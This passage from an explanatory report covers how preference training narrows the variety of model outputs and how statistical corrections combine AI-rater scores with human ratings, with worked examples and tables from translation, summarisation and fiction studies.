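Zhang and colleagues also show how this preference could narrow what a model writes. If several answers are equally good apart from how typical they are, training raises each one's original probability to a power:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

Here α is the strength of raters' preference for typical text, and β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a model asked for a joke about coffee gives one of three equally good jokes, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, so after training the model tells the first joke 78 per cent of the time, the second 17 per cent and the third 5 per cent. The penalty doesn't prevent this narrowing, because the original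 model already told the first joke most often.

The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average probability per word or part of a word. Their estimate therefore can't be used directly in the formula to predict how much a real model's answers will narrow. Typical answers may also be better in ways the correctness score doesn't measure, such as being easier to follow.

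Nik Khah and Bahreini had this problem when they tried to produce good but surprising stories. When they made Zephyr's word choices more random, its stories became less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a character asked why a river was missing from a map that had just shown it. They read eight pairs of stories without knowing which was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A rater with the same preference might just be noticing that surprising stories often have mistakes.

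Training doesn't seem to erase the less typical answers completely. Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Schaeffer and colleagues also made models' metaphors more varied by changing the request, for example by telling the model to write as a poet known for startling images. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, so some of the added variety may have been in the wording.

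### Do human or AI ratings narrow outputs more?

A human panel contains many tastes, but a reward model usually reduces the panel's choices to a single score, so much of that variety disappears before it reaches the trained model. This weakens one reason to expect AI ratings to narrow outputs more than human ratings do, which is that one AI rater can apply the same taste to millions of answers.

Zhang and colleagues provide a rough comparison by measuring how often the preferred answer in a pair was also the more typical one, according to five base models. If raters had no preference for typical text, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

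| Dataset | Who rated the answers | Preferred answer was more typical |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts | People | 52–56% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56–61% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58–60% |
| Skywork Preference | People and AI | 59–62% |

GPT-4 preferred typical text about as strongly as HelpSteer2's human raters did. The two human datasets differ more than HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback do, so the kind of text may matter more than the kind of rater. But the raters saw different answers in each dataset, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects.

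Ratings may not be the main cause of the narrowing. Before they learn from ratings, most chatbots go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini's study used a model from the other family to measure how surprising Zephyr's stories were, and they were 24.9 per cent less surprising after this stage than before it. After further training on preferences, the figure was 24.0 per cent, so the second stage did not make the stories more predictable by this measure.

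By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. It also describes how two researchers traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used to turn it into a chatbot. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs can be either less or more varied than the human texts they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

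There is no good reason yet to assume that replacing AI ratings with human ones would make a model's writing more varied. A direct test would collect human and AI ratings of the same answers, train one copy of a model on each set, and compare how varied the copies' outputs became. Lee and colleagues came closest by training summarisation models on each kind of feedback, but they mainly compared which summaries people preferred.

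## How many human ratings are still needed once an AI rater is used?

A developer doesn't have to choose between replacing people with an AI rater and doing without one. The AI rater can score every item while people score a random sample, and the developer can then use the sample to correct the AI's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method. For an average score, the formula is:

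corrected average = average AI score on all items + average of (human score − AI score) in the sample

Suppose an AI rater scores 1,000 summaries out of 10 and gives them an average of 8.0. People then score a random five. (Five is far too few in practice, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

| Summary | AI score | Human score | Human − AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
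| 3 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| **Average** | **8.2** | **6.8** | **−1.4** |

The AI rater gave the sample an average of 8.2 and the human raters gave it 6.8, so the AI rater's scores are 1.4 points too high on average. Subtracting 1.4 from the AI rater's average of 8.0 for all 1,000 summaries gives a corrected average of 6.6. This is lower than the 6.8 from the human scores alone because the AI rater scored the sample 0.2 points higher than the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly better than the rest.

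The correction makes the estimate more precise if the differences vary less than the human scores do. Here the variance is 0.3 for the differences and 0.7 for the human scores. But if the AI's scores had little to do with people's, subtracting them would only add noise. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the AI scores a weight, λ. The estimate then becomes:

human average in the sample + λ × (AI average on all items − AI average in the sample)

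A weight of 1 gives 6.8 + (8.0 − 8.2) = 6.6, as before, and a weight of 0 leaves out the AI scores. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on human scores alone. A constant bias in the AI scores doesn't affect the estimate. If the AI rater scored every summary 2 points higher, both AI averages would rise by 2 and the difference between them would stay the same.

### How much human rating does this save?

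The number of human ratings an AI rater saves depends on r, the correlation between AI and human scores on individual items. The AI scores account for a share r² of the variation in human scores, and people have to measure the rest. With the best weight on the AI scores and a very large number of AI-scored items, n human ratings combined with AI scores are about as informative as n/(1 − r²) human ratings alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the figure as n/(1 − r²(1 − n/N)) when there are only N items in total.

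| r | Worth of 100 human ratings, unlimited AI scores | Worth of 100 human ratings, 1,000 items in total | Human ratings that do the work of 100, unlimited AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 109 | 91 |
| 0.6 | 156 | 148 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 369 | 19 |

A mediocre AI rater therefore saves very little. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using one only if r² is at least 0.4 (r ≈ 0.63) and considers it too poor to use below 0.2 (r ≈ 0.45). Narayanan's largest AI rater, which correlated at 0.55 with the mean scores of SummEval's experts, falls between these thresholds. It would make 100 of those mean scores as informative as about 143 without it, but would save almost none of the crowd's work.

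Collecting more AI scores soon does little to reduce the number of human ratings needed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers a study that would need 200 human ratings without AI, where r² is 0.7. If the AI rater scores 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough, but scoring more items can't reduce that number below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. Researchers must also estimate r from a pilot study before running the real one. If the estimate is too high, they will collect too few human ratings, so Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low estimate.

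### The factor-of-two limit

Developers most want help evaluating their newest models, which may be better than any available AI rater. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that if the AI rater is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of correcting its ratings with human ones can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half.

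Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the AI rater misjudges 10 of the answers. At best, the AI rater rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. In this case r² is 0.44, and each human rating counts for as much as 1.8 would without the AI rater.

If the AI rater instead spots five wrong answers, misses the other five and rejects five correct ones, it is still right 90 per cent of the time. But r² falls to 0.20, so each human rating provides only 1.25 times as much information as it would without the AI rater. An AI rater that accepts every answer is also right 90 per cent of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that an AI rater will save much human work.

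The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that people check a simple random sample, and that the AI rater's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Dorner and colleagues found a similar limit for AI raters that give probabilities instead of verdicts, if the developer uses the standard correction. The limit rises if the AI rater makes fewer mistakes than the model. With half as many mistakes, human ratings could be worth up to four times as much. An AI rater can make fewer mistakes than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model evaluates a weak one.

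The researchers also calculated the largest share of human labels that an AI rater could save, using real models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers. The saving was less than half in nearly every case, and often much less. The exception was when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

### What if there is no right answer?

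When a task has no answer key, the developer has to treat people's choices as correct. A model's accuracy is then its win rate, and the AI rater's accuracy is how often it agrees with people. If a new model wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and the AI rater agrees with people 70 per cent of the time, the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply, because the rater is more accurate than the model.

The savings may still be small. If people and the AI rater each choose each of the two models about half the time, the correlation between their choices, r, is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 70 per cent gives an r of 0.4, which makes 100 human choices as informative as 119 would be without the AI rater. To make them as informative as 200, the AI rater would have to agree with people 85 per cent of the time, and people seldom agree with one another that often.

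In OpenAI's GDPval, the automated grader agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time. At that rate, r would be about 0.32, and 100 expert comparisons combined with the grader's ratings would be worth about 111 expert comparisons alone. A grader that matched the 71 per cent agreement between experts would raise that figure only to about 121.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, showed how disagreement between people limits the saving. Even if an AI rater's scores rose and fell exactly with the average that an unlimited number of people would give, the developer would still need human ratings to find out whether it was too generous, and those ratings would vary from person to person. If one person's reliability is R1, n human ratings combined with this perfect AI rater are worth at most n/(1 − R1) human ratings alone.

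The table applies this limit to four ways in which crowd workers judged the language of news summaries.

| What workers did | Reliability of one worker | Most that 100 ratings could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rated fluency | 0.45 | 181 |
| Rated overall quality | 0.50 | 200 |
| Rated lack of repetition | 0.62 | 264 |
| Edited the summary to improve it | 0.74 | 378 |

Editing gave more consistent results because the researchers could measure how much of the text each worker changed, but it cost about 40 cents per summary, compared with 15 cents for ratings. The savings in the study, which also covered answers to questions, were only 7 to 13 per cent because the automatic metrics of 2018 predicted people's judgements poorly.

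For fiction, even a perfect AI rater may add very little to human ratings. Agreement among Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers had a kappa of 0.08. If we treat that as the reliability of one reader, 100 readers' choices combined with a perfect AI rater's would be only as informative as 109 readers' choices alone. A developer who wants to know the average reader's opinion of a new model's stories will need nearly as many readers as without the AI rater.

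Asking several people to rate each item doesn't get around this limit, because their average is more reliable but takes more ratings. If each rating costs the same, a developer who only wants an overall average should spread the ratings over as many items as possible. Measuring how much people disagree still requires several ratings of the same item.

### Savings in translation

The best recent measurements come from translation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calculated how much human rating each automatic metric would save when developers compare two translation systems, using six datasets from the WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024. The table shows the metric that saved the most in each dataset, along with BLEU, an older word-matching metric.

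| Data | Best metric | Correlation with people's average scores for systems | Human ratings saved | Saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX-XL | 0.94 | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX-XXL | 0.95 | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.94 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.99 | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.99 | 10.1% | 1.6% |
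| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 0.92 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

These metrics scored whole systems much as people did, but they reduced the number of human ratings needed by less than a fifth. The reduction depends on how well a metric predicts the difference between people's scores for two translations of the same segment, which is harder than predicting a system's average or the score of a single translation. In the Czech–Ukrainian data, the typical correlation was 0.43 for single scores and 0.25 for differences.

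GEMBA-MQM, the rater based on GPT-4, saved 9.0 per cent of human ratings for English–Chinese and 6.2 per cent for Japanese–English. Newer AI raters may save more. But the savings may be small partly because the human raters disagreed with each other, which better metrics can't change. Gao and colleagues did not model this disagreement separately.

Whether people rate the same segments for every system often matters more than the metric. If they rate different segments for each system, a developer needs 16 to 181 per cent more human ratings for the same precision, depending on the data.

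### Does a very good AI rater need correcting?

An AI rater can need correction even when it agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated studies that used biased AI raters to compare two equally good sets of outputs. For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement with people was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent rater has little random error to hide a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference.

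The same thing can happen with real data. When Gao and colleagues used GEMBA scores alone, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30 per cent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 per cent of the time.

An AI rater can rank better models below worse ones. Suppose the rater answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. On the 20 questions the rater gets wrong, it marks a model's answer correct only when the model is wrong too. It therefore gives A 80 + 15 = 95 points and B 80 + 10 = 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on questions with two possible answers when the models being judged correctly answer every question the rater does, and more.

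The AI rater overrates A by 10 points but scores B correctly, so correcting both models' scores by the same amount would leave them in the wrong order. The developer therefore needs human ratings of outputs from each model, including every new one.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated items for each system or condition. The developer should choose them at random and shouldn't use them to improve the AI rater's instructions. If the developer does, the AI rater may do unusually well on those items, and the correction will be too small. Small samples can also cause the usual statistical tests to produce too many false positives. In simulations with only 20 human-rated items, Gao and colleagues found that the standard corrected test detected a nonexistent difference up to 12.3 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent.

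### Should people rate only the doubtful items?

Many developers would rather have people check the items the AI rater is unsure about than a random sample. This makes sense for catching individual mistakes, but it can distort an average.

Suppose an AI rater is unsure about 200 of 1,000 summaries. On average, it scores these 200 summaries 2 points too high and the other 800 half a point too high. If people rate only the 200 and the developer keeps the AI's scores for the rest, the average will still be 0.4 points too high. If the developer instead subtracts 2 points from every AI score, the average will be 1.2 points too low. The correct adjustment is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points, which the developer can only find by having people also rate some of the 800 summaries the AI was confident about.

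People can still rate a larger share of the doubtful items, provided the developer chooses items at random within each group and weights the groups correctly. In one of Kim's examples, two groups have 500 items each, and r² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Under the best plan, people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total, compared with about 102 if they rated the same share of both groups. In Kim's other examples, the saving was at most 12.9 per cent, and barely 2 per cent when the AI rater predicted people's ratings only moderately better in one group than in the other.

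Developers may also want to choose which items people rate next based on the ratings they already have, for instance by collecting more comparisons between nearly tied models. Most correction methods don't allow for this, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to handle it.

All of this depends on knowing which items are doubtful. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) proposes a better way to estimate how confident a developer can be that an AI judgement will agree with people's. But an AI rater can be confident and correct about which option most people prefer, even when people are divided. If 60 per cent of readers prefer story A and 40 per cent prefer story B, an AI rater that predicts the majority's choice should be very confident in A. A developer who sends only low-confidence items to people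 would never learn that 40 per cent prefer B.

Leaving out the doubtful items is worse. Dorner and colleagues warn that if an AI rater declines to judge when it is unsure, and does so more often for good models than for bad ones or the reverse, the comparison between models becomes biased. For example, an AI rater might skip a new model's most original stories because they are unlike anything it has seen, and so judge the model on its more conventional work.

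### What correction cannot fix

Correcting an AI rater's average score does not correct its individual scores. If the rater overrates long summaries, subtracting 1.4 points from every score leaves that bias unchanged. A model trained on the adjusted scores would still learn to write long summaries.

The correction also treats the human ratings as the truth, so it reproduces the panel's average opinion, including any mistakes. Kim says the method does not address unreliable or inconsistent human raters. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which adjusts AI ratings in a different way, also acknowledges that its method inherits the limitations of the human ratings it uses.

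Suppose an AI rater agreed with SummEval's experts and gave summaries like the one with the manhole cover an average of 2.0 out of 5 for consistency, while the crowd gave them 3.4. A developer who used the crowd's ratings to correct the AI rater's accurate average would make it 1.4 points too high.
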